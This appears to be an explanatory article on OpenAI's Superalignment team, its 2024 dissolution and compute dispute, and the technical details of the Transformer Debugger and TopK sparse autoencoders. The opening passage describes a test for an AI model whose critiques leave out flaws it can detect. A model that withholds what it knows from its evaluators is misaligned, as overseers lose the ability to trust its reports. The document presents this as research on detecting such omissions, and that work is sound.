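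Leike also proposed a way to test, without understanding an AI assistant's internals, whether it leaves things out of its evaluations. Researchers plant flaws in answers and train a copy of the assistant to tell the flawed versions from the originals. They then ask the assistant to critique the flawed answers and count how often it mentions the flaws. If the trained copy is right 90% of the time but the critiques mention the flaw only 60% of the time (again invented figures), the model has information that its critiques omit. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would be a warning, but it would not show where the missing information is in the network or why the critiques omit it.

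He did not think the plan depended on interpretability, which he called "neither necessary, nor sufficient". Researchers might align a model by studying only its behavior, and he had no good account of how a complete understanding of today's networks would by itself align a superintelligence. But he thought it would be crazy not to try interpretability. Researchers can record every activation in a network exactly and change any of them at will, which no brain scanner allows. Interpreting the activations is difficult because training favors efficient computation and does not push the network toward concepts people would recognize.

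Leike said that learning something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4 would be a major success. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training on human feedback, so a flaw in it can cause that model to behave badly. In his view, no interpretability result on language models had yet been that useful. He singled out causal tests and automation as directions for research. He wanted causal tests because his group had found a neuron that fired on text about Canada but had seen only a correlation. He wanted automation because a method has to work on individual neurons to avoid missing details and on the whole model to see how they fit together. He admitted that single neurons were "not quite the right thing to interpret". He told Filan that the field needed both a better unit and methods that scale, and that finding the unit was plausibly much harder.

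The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, was on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising superhuman AI.

OpenAI also funded outside research through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Interpretability was one of the named subjects, and OpenAI asked whether it could lead to "an AI lie detector". In November 2024, when the team that had started the program no longer existed, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced that it had won funding from the program for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research on the internal reasoning of language models. The department said the program's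 acceptance rate was below 2%.

### The Transformer Debugger

In March 2024 the team released the Transformer Debugger, a tool for studying one behavior of a small language model at a time. Users start with a question about how the model processes a particular piece of text, such as why it outputs token A instead of token B, or why a given attention head attends to a given token (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, *Transformer Debugger*, 2024).

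Their demonstration uses GPT-2 Small and a task called indirect object identification. Nanda gives an example in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*: *After John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bottle of milk to*. The sentence should end in *Mary*, so they use the debugger to investigate why the model prefers *Mary* to *John*.

A convenient measure of the preference is the difference between the scores that the model computes for the two names before it turns scores into probabilities:

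d = score(Mary) − score(John)

The model assigns *Mary* e^d times the probability of *John*. In an invented example, d is 3, so the odds are about 20 to 1. A researcher ablates one attention head and d falls to 1.2, which reduces the odds to about 3 to 1. The head therefore accounted for 1.8 of the original 3. The researcher can repeat this for other components to find which ones matter for this sentence.

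The debugger identifies such components among the model's attention heads, MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder latents. OpenAI had trained the autoencoders on both the attention and the MLP parts of the model. Next to each component, the debugger shows an automatically written explanation of what activates it most strongly, as in the 2023 neuron work. An explanation of an attention head has to mention two tokens, because a head connects one position to another. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head*, which reuses the debugger's prompts, includes the explanation "attends to the token 'iPhone' from the token 'Android'".

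The debugger also traces the connections between important components, since a circuit includes both. In the example, the components that favor *Mary* include the name mover heads, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. They attend to *Mary* rather than *John* because some earlier heads detect that *John* occurs twice, and others use this to turn the name movers' attention away from it. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had worked out this circuit in 2022, and Nanda says it has 26 heads. The debugger's documentation, copied by Ecosyste.ms, links to a two-part video on investigating the name movers.

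InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024) quotes Leike calling the debugger a quick and easy way "to discover circuits manually". Its main advantage was speed, since a researcher could try an idea before writing any code. It also combined the explanations of neurons with a causal test. Huang and colleagues had found that such explanations were often wrong, but a user could ablate a neuron to see whether it affected the prediction.

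Ablating a component can understate its normal importance, though. The Redwood researchers found that when someone removes the main name movers, backup heads take over much of their work. Mossing and colleagues demonstrated the debugger on a circuit that others had already published, which shows how the tool works but is weak evidence that it would find an unknown circuit, particularly in a much larger model. Because a person still chose each step, the debugger did little for Leike's other aim of covering a whole model automatically.

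### The departures of May 2024

The team's position had weakened well before the spring. In November 2023 Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said that Sutskever never came back to work and took no further part in directing it. If so, Leike ran the team without his co-leader for about half of its existence.

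On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), Leike followed immediately with a post that read "I resigned", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, had already left, reportedly fired for leaking information. Leike's last day was 16 May, according to a post of his reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday 17 May, but that is when Leike explained it publicly.

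He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research.

News of the team's end came out the same day. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) described as effectively dissolving the team. Kahn reports that the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Schulman, a co-founder who co-wrote the 2022 plan, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. By the end of the month, OpenAI had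 also announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders.

### What happened to the 20%

Four days after Leike's explanation, Kahn published the fullest account of the compute pledge. Six anonymous people familiar with the team told him it never received close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had an ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

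Five sources supported Leike's account and said access got worse after the board crisis, while one said the problem had existed from the start.

It's hard to say exactly how much compute OpenAI owed the team, because the pledge can be read in several ways. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023, 20% could mean 200 units spread evenly over four years, or 50 a year, but it could also mean 200 units every year. A source told Kahn that nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount, and that the company could have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. If so, a shortfall after ten months would not yet have broken the pledge. The pledge also counted only compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

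OpenAI could also argue that work elsewhere in the company counted toward the pledge, since it had promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that it expected many teams to contribute. It did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so his report rests on testimony, without internal figures from either side. But the sources agree on the main point, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. This is good evidence that the team got much less compute than it had expected, though weaker evidence that OpenAI broke a precise commitment.

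Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a reply on X and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn interpreted as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. The passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%.

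### Which interpretability researchers left and which stayed

Saunders, who had managed the interpretability team, left in February 2024, before the release of the debugger he had contributed to. Leike joined Anthropic later in May. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey by Arb Research, lists him as Anthropic's head of Scalable Alignment and Olah as its head of Interpretability. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months after taking charge of OpenAI's alignment research. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Wu, who had led the neuron project with Saunders, had also left by April 2025, when the two signed a court brief as former employees.

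After these departures, most of the people who had managed interpretability at OpenAI were gone, but several of those who did the technical work remained. Of the debugger's eleven contributors, Dan Mossing, Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour were still publishing interpretability research there in 2025. Mossing and Dupré la Tour worked on the features behind emergent misalignment, and Gao and Mossing on transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Neither paper lists Steven Bills, Henk Tillman or Nick Cammarata as an author. They may have left OpenAI, or they may have moved to other projects there, as most of the old Clarity team had done in 2021.

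Interpretability also continued as organized work at OpenAI after the Superalignment team ended. Arb Research lists an interpretability team within OpenAI's Safety Systems group in 2025, but no named successor to Superalignment.

How much the upheaval damaged the research can only be inferred. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but didn't say whether these included interpretability. The group did complete at least one large project. OpenAI published its work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 in June 2024, and Willison pointed out that two of its authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left less than a month earlier. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not changed the debugger's code since 4 June 2024, although a research tool can be abandoned for many reasons.

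OpenAI published its next major interpretability paper in June 2025, about a year after the one on GPT-4. The reorganization may not explain the wait, because thirteen months had passed between the neuron explanations and the GPT-4 paper, and the team was intact for most of that time. The later work dealt more with misbehavior in existing models, which fits the priorities that Altman and Brockman described. However, Leike had said in 2023 that he wanted to use interpretability to learn something new about OpenAI's largest reward model, so the interest in current models predates his departure.

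## The TopK sparse autoencoder and how it was trained

In its June 2024 paper on GPT-4, OpenAI tried to explain directions in the model's activations instead of individual neurons. Gao's 2023 search had already found directions that were easier to explain than neurons, but it found them one at a time, by fitting each to an explanation. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of directions together, from the activations alone. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on language model activations and found directions that people could often interpret. Researchers call the approach dictionary learning because the autoencoder reconstructs every activation vector from the same set of learned directions.

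Most of this early work used fairly small autoencoders on small models, because larger ones were hard to train. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described a recipe meant to work on any language model. They kept most of Anthropic's design and replaced the part that makes the latents sparse.

### The standard autoencoder and its penalty

Researchers run the language model on text, record the residual stream vector x at one layer for every token, and train the autoencoder to reproduce x. Gao and colleagues used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough that it should contain many features, but not so late that it mainly serves to predict the next token.

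The standard design has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder converts the d numbers in x into n latents, where n is usually much larger than d. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and a latent's activation depends on how far x extends along its row. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of W_dec, one column per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. The vector b_pre starts out as a typical activation vector, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and b_enc is a constant for each latent. Training minimizes the loss

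L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use a large share of its latents on every token, and no single latent would need to represent anything in particular.

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute. It is imperfect because it penalizes one latent with activation 2 as much as two latents with activation 1, although the first solution is sparser.

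The penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose a single latent represents a feature that is present at strength a, and its decoder column has length 1. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at

z = a − λ/2

Every active latent therefore ends up too weak by λ/2, an effect known as shrinkage. A larger λ turns off more latents but weakens the remaining ones further. The columns also need a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing x̂ by halving all its activations and doubling its columns.

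λ is also hard to choose because researchers find out how many latents it leaves active only after training. Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ and four learning rates for their ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. With one alternative design, every autoencoder they trained on that model had fewer than 25 active latents per token, even with a small penalty.

### Keeping the k largest latents

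Their replacement comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey on k-sparse autoencoders. The encoder computes all n values, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The decoder stays the same, and the loss is only the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK fixes the number of active latents at k, so there is no λ to tune and nothing shrinks the activations. OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU after the selection, but this did not visibly affect training because the k largest values are almost always positive. Removing b_enc did not change the final error, though training took slightly longer to converge.

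In this invented example, the activation vector has three dimensions, b_pre is zero, and the autoencoder has four latents. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. The input is x = (4, 1, 3).

| | Cat | Car | Music | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) |
| Value before selection | 4 | 1 | 3 | −3.2 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
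| Best activations under an L1 penalty, λ = 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

TopK keeps the cat and music latents, and the decoder returns (4, 0, 3). Only the car component is missing, so the squared error is 1. An L1 penalty can also turn off the car latent, but λ has to be at least 2 because the car component has strength 1. At λ = 2, the penalty also reduces the other two latents by 1 each. The same two latents are active as with TopK, but the reconstruction is (3, 0, 2) and the squared error is 3.

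Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in real autoencoders by holding a trained encoder's choice of active latents fixed and calculating the activations that would have given the lowest error. For ReLU autoencoders, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's own, as the formula predicts. For TopK, the corrections were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward. Correcting the activations would remove the whole difference between the two methods in the toy example, but it removed only part of the difference in the real autoencoders, so TopK must have had some further advantage, such as better directions or a better choice of latents for each token.

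### Dead latents

Only the k selected latents affect x̂, so the reconstruction error provides no training signal for the others. In the example, training on the token does not change the car and winter latents. A latent that is never among the k largest can remain unused for the rest of training.

Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. Dead latents also occur in other types of sparse autoencoder, and the problem gets worse as autoencoders get larger. An Anthropic team had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 Small, with about two million latents and no countermeasures, up to 90% died. Dead latents waste computing power and leave fewer directions for the reconstruction, which makes it substantially worse.

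One of the two remedies was to start each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column. The researchers drew the decoder's columns at random and initialized W_enc as the transpose of W_dec, apart from scale. The two matrices could then diverge during training. This probably works because a latent starts out adding back the same direction that activates it. If the directions were unrelated, a latent activated by cats might add something to do with music, and training would first have to suppress it. Anthropic's researchers introduced the same change at about the same time.

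The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues named AuxK. It resembles an earlier Anthropic method called ghost grads. On each token, the autoencoder first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. It then takes the k_aux dead latents with the highest values and uses the decoder columns of these latents alone to produce a second vector, ê, as an estimate of e. The full loss is

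L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

They typically set k_aux to 512 and α to 1/32, and found that training was not very sensitive to either number. In the toy example, e is (0, 1, 0), the missing car component. If the car latent were dead and pointed in a slightly wrong direction, the auxiliary loss would turn it toward (0, 1, 0), and it could then enter the top two on a later token with a stronger car component. The extra loss increased the computation needed for training by only about 10%, because both reconstructions use the same encoder calculation. At large scale, the loss very occasionally produced an undefined number, which they replaced with zero so that it would not ruin the run.

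With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest autoencoder, or about 1.1 million, were dead. Anthropic's figures imply that about 65% of the latents in its autoencoder were dead, although that autoencoder was twice as large and was trained on a different model.

The 10-million-token limit is somewhat arbitrary for such large autoencoders. A feature that occurs once in 20 million tokens would appear around 2,000 times in the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train this autoencoder, which could be enough for it to learn the feature. But the feature's latent would count as dead more than half of the time, and during those periods the auxiliary loss would train it on errors from unrelated text.

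OpenAI reused these settings on GPT-4o a year later. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists 2.1 million latents, k = 64, and the same values for the auxiliary loss and the 10-million-token limit. Other researchers still use the auxiliary loss. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026) applied it to autoencoders for an image model.

### Training 16 million latents

The largest autoencoder was too big for one processor, so the researchers split it into 512 parts. Each part computed its latents and shared its highest values with the others, because TopK keeps the k largest latents overall, not the k largest in each part. To use so many processors efficiently, the researchers trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, whereas earlier work had typically used 2,048 or 4,096.

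Sparsity saved a lot of computation. With k = 32, for example, the decoder needs only 32 columns for each token. Most of the calculations that update the weights can also skip inactive latents, but the encoder still has to compute every latent to find the largest ones. Gao and colleagues put the theoretical saving at up to sixfold, and reported that a naive program could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

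The researchers also rescaled the decoder columns to length 1 after every step. TopK does not require this, since it has no sparsity penalty that could be reduced by changing the columns' scale, but it lowered the error slightly. For GPT-4, they had to limit the size of individual updates because training otherwise became unstable at higher learning rates.

### Multi-TopK

An autoencoder trained with one value of k may not work well with another. Nobody knows in advance which k gives the most interpretable latents, and training a separate autoencoder for each value takes a lot of compute. Ideally, users could train one autoencoder, sort its latents by activation, and keep as many as they wanted, with each additional latent improving the reconstruction.

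Ordinary TopK has this property only up to roughly the k used in training. Keeping slightly more latents still helps, but keeping many more makes the reconstruction substantially worse. In the toy example, training with k = 2 never uses the third-largest value, so the car latent could be 2.5 instead of 1, since both are below 3. Keeping three latents would then give (4, 2.5, 3), with a squared error of 2.25, which is worse than leaving the car out.

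Multi-TopK trains on several values of k at once. Gao and colleagues used

L = L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the reconstruction error with k latents. For k = 32, the autoencoder also has to reconstruct x from its 128 largest latents, and this second error counts for one eighth as much. That was enough to make the reconstruction improve steadily with every number of latents they tried. It also let them replace the fixed number with a fixed threshold after training, so that some tokens use more latents than others, with almost no loss in reconstruction. With ordinary TopK, a threshold that let through more than k latents on average did worse than simply keeping a larger fixed number.

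Multi-TopK has a slightly higher error at k itself. For this reason, a co-author recommended training several autoencoders, in a discussion under the forum post that announced the paper and shared its title, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The main text of the peer-reviewed version (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) omits Multi-TopK.

### Comparison with ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders

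By early 2024 other researchers had proposed solutions to shrinkage. ProLU, by Glen Taggart, gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. Gated autoencoders, from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compute which latents are active separately from how active they are.

Gao and colleagues compared the designs at equal sparsity. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU or ProLU and about the same error as Gated. With 128 active latents per token, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as the total number of latents grew. Because the other designs cannot produce exactly 128 active latents, the researchers estimated those designs' errors from autoencoders with somewhat more and somewhat fewer active latents.

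The researchers also replaced x with x̂ while GPT-2 Small was running and measured how much worse its next-token predictions became. On this test, with 131,072 latents, TopK did better than all three alternatives, including Gated. At the same reconstruction error, it also worsened the predictions less than the others did, so its errors must have fallen more on parts of x that the predictions do not depend on. Tests on GPT-4 gave similar results, though they were less confident in those runs.

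TopK's advantage over ReLU is convincing because later benchmarks also showed it. The result for Gated is less certain. TopK's developers compared it with their own versions of the competing methods, although they tuned these with several penalties and learning rates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that published comparisons of Gated and TopK differ in how they match the number of latents, measure error and treat dead latents.

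### BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. Gao and colleagues called this probably suboptimal and said they would rather fix the average number. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) nearly does this by keeping the B × k largest values across a whole batch of B tokens.

If the toy autoencoder receives a second token, x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), with k still 2, TopK keeps two latents for each token, and the squared errors add up to 1.01. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 4, 3 and 1 from the first and 0.4 from the second. The total error falls to 0.10 with the same average sparsity. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

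BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. Some tokens had only one active latent and others more than 80, which supports the view that a fixed k is too rigid. The researchers did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret.

They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, a later design from Google DeepMind. JumpReLU uses the same kind of threshold as ProLU but penalizes the number of active latents directly, and is trained with an approximate gradient. BatchTopK did better on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error but preserved the model's predictions better only in the sparsest setting, k = 16.

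Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *SAEBench*, training more than 200 autoencoders in seven designs and scoring them on eight measures. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK best preserved the language model's predictions. TopK came second, followed by JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, a variant called p-anneal and finally ReLU. Between 100 and 500 active latents, most of the differences disappeared, although p-anneal and ReLU still did worse. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), TopK also did better than JumpReLU at about 20 active latents per token, but the two were close at about 640.

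Matryoshka, only fifth in that ranking, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. It addresses a problem called feature absorption. An autoencoder might have one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word *snake*. On *snake* it can activate only the second and so use one latent instead of two, and the S latent comes to mean "begins with S, except for *snake*". A researcher who relied on the S latent would miss some cases without knowing which. In most designs, absorption gets worse as the number of latents grows.

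Matryoshka autoencoders use BatchTopK's selection but calculate the error several times, each time with a larger group of latents:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The sum might run over m = 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, and training usually adds an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The first group has to reconstruct x without help from the later ones, so it tends to learn general features and cannot leave the exceptions to more specific latents. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these autoencoders saw the same data in the same order as SAEBench's other designs and used the same training settings, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the result.

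Karvonen and colleagues found, however, that Matryoshka was often no better above 200 active latents. They also found that its lead in removing unwanted associations was clear on Gemma but did not appear on a much smaller model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the gains on absorption come from tests about first letters. Experiments with board games, where the correct features are known, showed no difference between the designs.

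*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features, because the true features of a real model are unknown. It did not test plain TopK. Matryoshka recovered the features best, although its reconstructions were poor, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. Matching Pursuit, which selects its k latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. Gao and colleagues' case for TopK over Gated and ProLU is based on reconstruction and next-token predictions, so it does not establish which of those designs has the best latents.

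## Scaling laws and quality tests for autoencoders on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. To see how the results change with size, they also trained many smaller autoencoders on GPT-4, on smaller models of the same design and on GPT-2 Small. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the OpenAI blog post that announced the work, shows a latent that responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Other GPT-4 latents respond to a single concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. These examples are weak evidence about the typical latent because the researchers picked them.

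### Error against compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources spent on it. Gao and colleagues used a normalized error, which divides an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the average scores 1. For GPT-4 they fitted

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

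where C is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

With one millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the formula gives an error of 0.269. Ten times as much compute lowers the error to 0.237, which is a reduction of 12% in the total and 18% in the part above 0.09. Halving the part above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held that far beyond the data, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15.

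This law describes the lowest error the researchers could reach with a given budget, whether or not training had finished. They called the approach "arguably unprincipled", because the latents are what they wanted from training, and an autoencoder with more latents can reach a low error more easily. So they also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

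L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, this simplifies to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. For k = 128, the exponent is −0.221, so the error falls faster as latents are added. The formula gives these values:

| | 10,000 latents | 100,000 latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| k = 128 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

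It holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector. Beyond that, reconstruction becomes trivial.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar scaling laws for autoencoders trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. The exponents for the number of latents range from −0.12 to −0.18, and the error also fell faster with a larger k. These fits have no constant term, so their exponents are not directly comparable with the ones for GPT-4.

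On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. The compute per token grows in proportion to n because the encoder has to compute every latent. Ten times as many latents therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence. OpenAI said that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. If the same trend continued, a billion latents would need roughly 900 times the compute of 16 million. The trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no text to learn from, and the compute needed would then rise even faster.

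In the series of models built like GPT-4, autoencoders trained on the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

### The error that does not go away

Each formula contains a term that does not shrink as autoencoders get larger, and the formulas fitted the data substantially worse without it. Scaling laws for language models also have such a term, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gao and colleagues had not expected one for autoencoders, since a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct any set of activations.

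They suspect that activations are a mixture of components, some more structured than others. To see what happens without any structure, they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The error fell with the number of latents n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for real activations. At these rates, ten times as many latents reduce the error by 9% for noise and 45% for real activations. If GPT-4's activations contain some noise, the error from that noise would fall so slowly that it would look constant over the range they tested.

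The remaining error could be pure noise, which would be harmless to lose, but it could also contain information that GPT-4 uses and that a short sum of directions represents badly. The fits cannot distinguish these possibilities. The size of the term is also uncertain. The estimate is 0.09 from the compute formula, but 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512 from the joint formula. These estimates are extrapolated from autoencoders with higher errors.

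### Why a low error is not enough

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its latents mean nothing. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of unlimited latents and k = 1, where the autoencoder could assign a separate latent to every activation vector. In the earlier example, a latent pointing along (4, 1, 3) would reconstruct that token perfectly, but it would represent only that token's mixture of cat, car and music.

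If k is too large, the autoencoder can learn the directions in which activations vary most and use many of them on almost every token. On GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this began at around k = 256 and was clear at k = 512.

For these reasons, the researchers used four other tests of quality. They ran two of them, on explanations and on ablation, only on GPT-2 Small.

### Running GPT-4 on reconstructions

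In the downstream loss test, the researchers ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions and recorded how much the model's loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions, rose. They also used this replacement test to compare TopK with other designs.

Earlier papers had compared this rise in loss with the rise from setting the residual stream vector to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss. This figure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. As an invented example, if GPT-4's normal loss were 2.0 and its loss with a zeroed vector were 12.0, recovering 98.2% of the difference would give a loss of 2.18. A rise of 0.18 can cancel the gains from a great deal of training, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

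Gao and colleagues found that a language model would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations.

The part that the autoencoder misses is probably not just noise, because GPT-4 predicts text much worse without it. But the figure is an average and doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4 running on reconstructions might do well on common subjects and badly on rare ones whose features have no latent, whereas a model trained on a tenth of the compute would be somewhat worse at most things. That would be a serious problem for safety work, since dangerous behavior may be rare in ordinary text, and someone who examined only the latents would miss it.

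The figure also comes from one layer and passages of 64 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they carry more features, so the result would probably be worse on long documents.

Among autoencoders with the same k, downstream loss closely followed reconstruction error. The scaling laws therefore have some practical meaning, because larger autoencoders preserved more of the information the model uses as well as more of the activations.

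### Looking for expected features

The probe test starts with features that a good autoencoder ought to find, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, covering nine European languages, people's occupations, phrases such as *blood pressure*, and whether GPT-2 wrote a text, among other things. For each task, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on every latent separately and kept the lowest loss:

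min over i, w, b of E[−y log σ(w zᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w zᵢ + b))]

Here y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, zᵢ is the value of latent i before TopK, w and b are numbers the probe learns, σ converts the result into a probability, and E is the average over examples. If one latent is high on Spanish text and low on everything else, its probe can give the right answer to the Spanish question a probability near 1, and the loss is close to 0. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 when half of the answers are yes.

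On GPT-2 Small, autoencoders with more latents generally did better. Raising k helped at first and then hurt. TopK did better than ReLU, and the best latents did much better than the best single dimensions of the residual stream. On GPT-4, single dimensions had an average loss of 0.600, and the autoencoders had a lower loss. Their scores improved during training, although they were not trained for these tasks. In the largest autoencoder, the relevant latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

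This is reasonable evidence that training finds properties that people recognize. However, single dimensions are an easy baseline to beat, because the superposition hypothesis predicts that they will be hard to interpret. A larger autoencoder also has more latents to choose the best from, so its score could improve even if the typical latent did not. Gao and colleagues described the measure as quite noisy and said it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

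### Precision and recall of simple explanations

The simulation score from 2023 rewards explanations that are too broad, and the researchers found that this gets worse as latents become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G) instead, a method that Alex Foote and colleagues published in 2023. It explains a latent with a collection of short token patterns, which it builds in three steps:

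1. For a text that activates the latent, find the shortest stretch ending at the active token that still produces at least half of the original activation.
2. Replace the tokens in that stretch with a padding token to see which ones don't matter, and turn those into wildcards.
3. Insert a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on the position in the text.

For a latent that fires at the end of *don't stop* and *can't stop*, this should give those two phrases as patterns, not the word *stop* alone. The researchers built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and used another 16 to measure recall, defined as in Huang and colleagues' test of neuron explanations. For one latent shown in Gao and colleagues' preprint, the explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, the precision was 0.06 and the recall 0.05.

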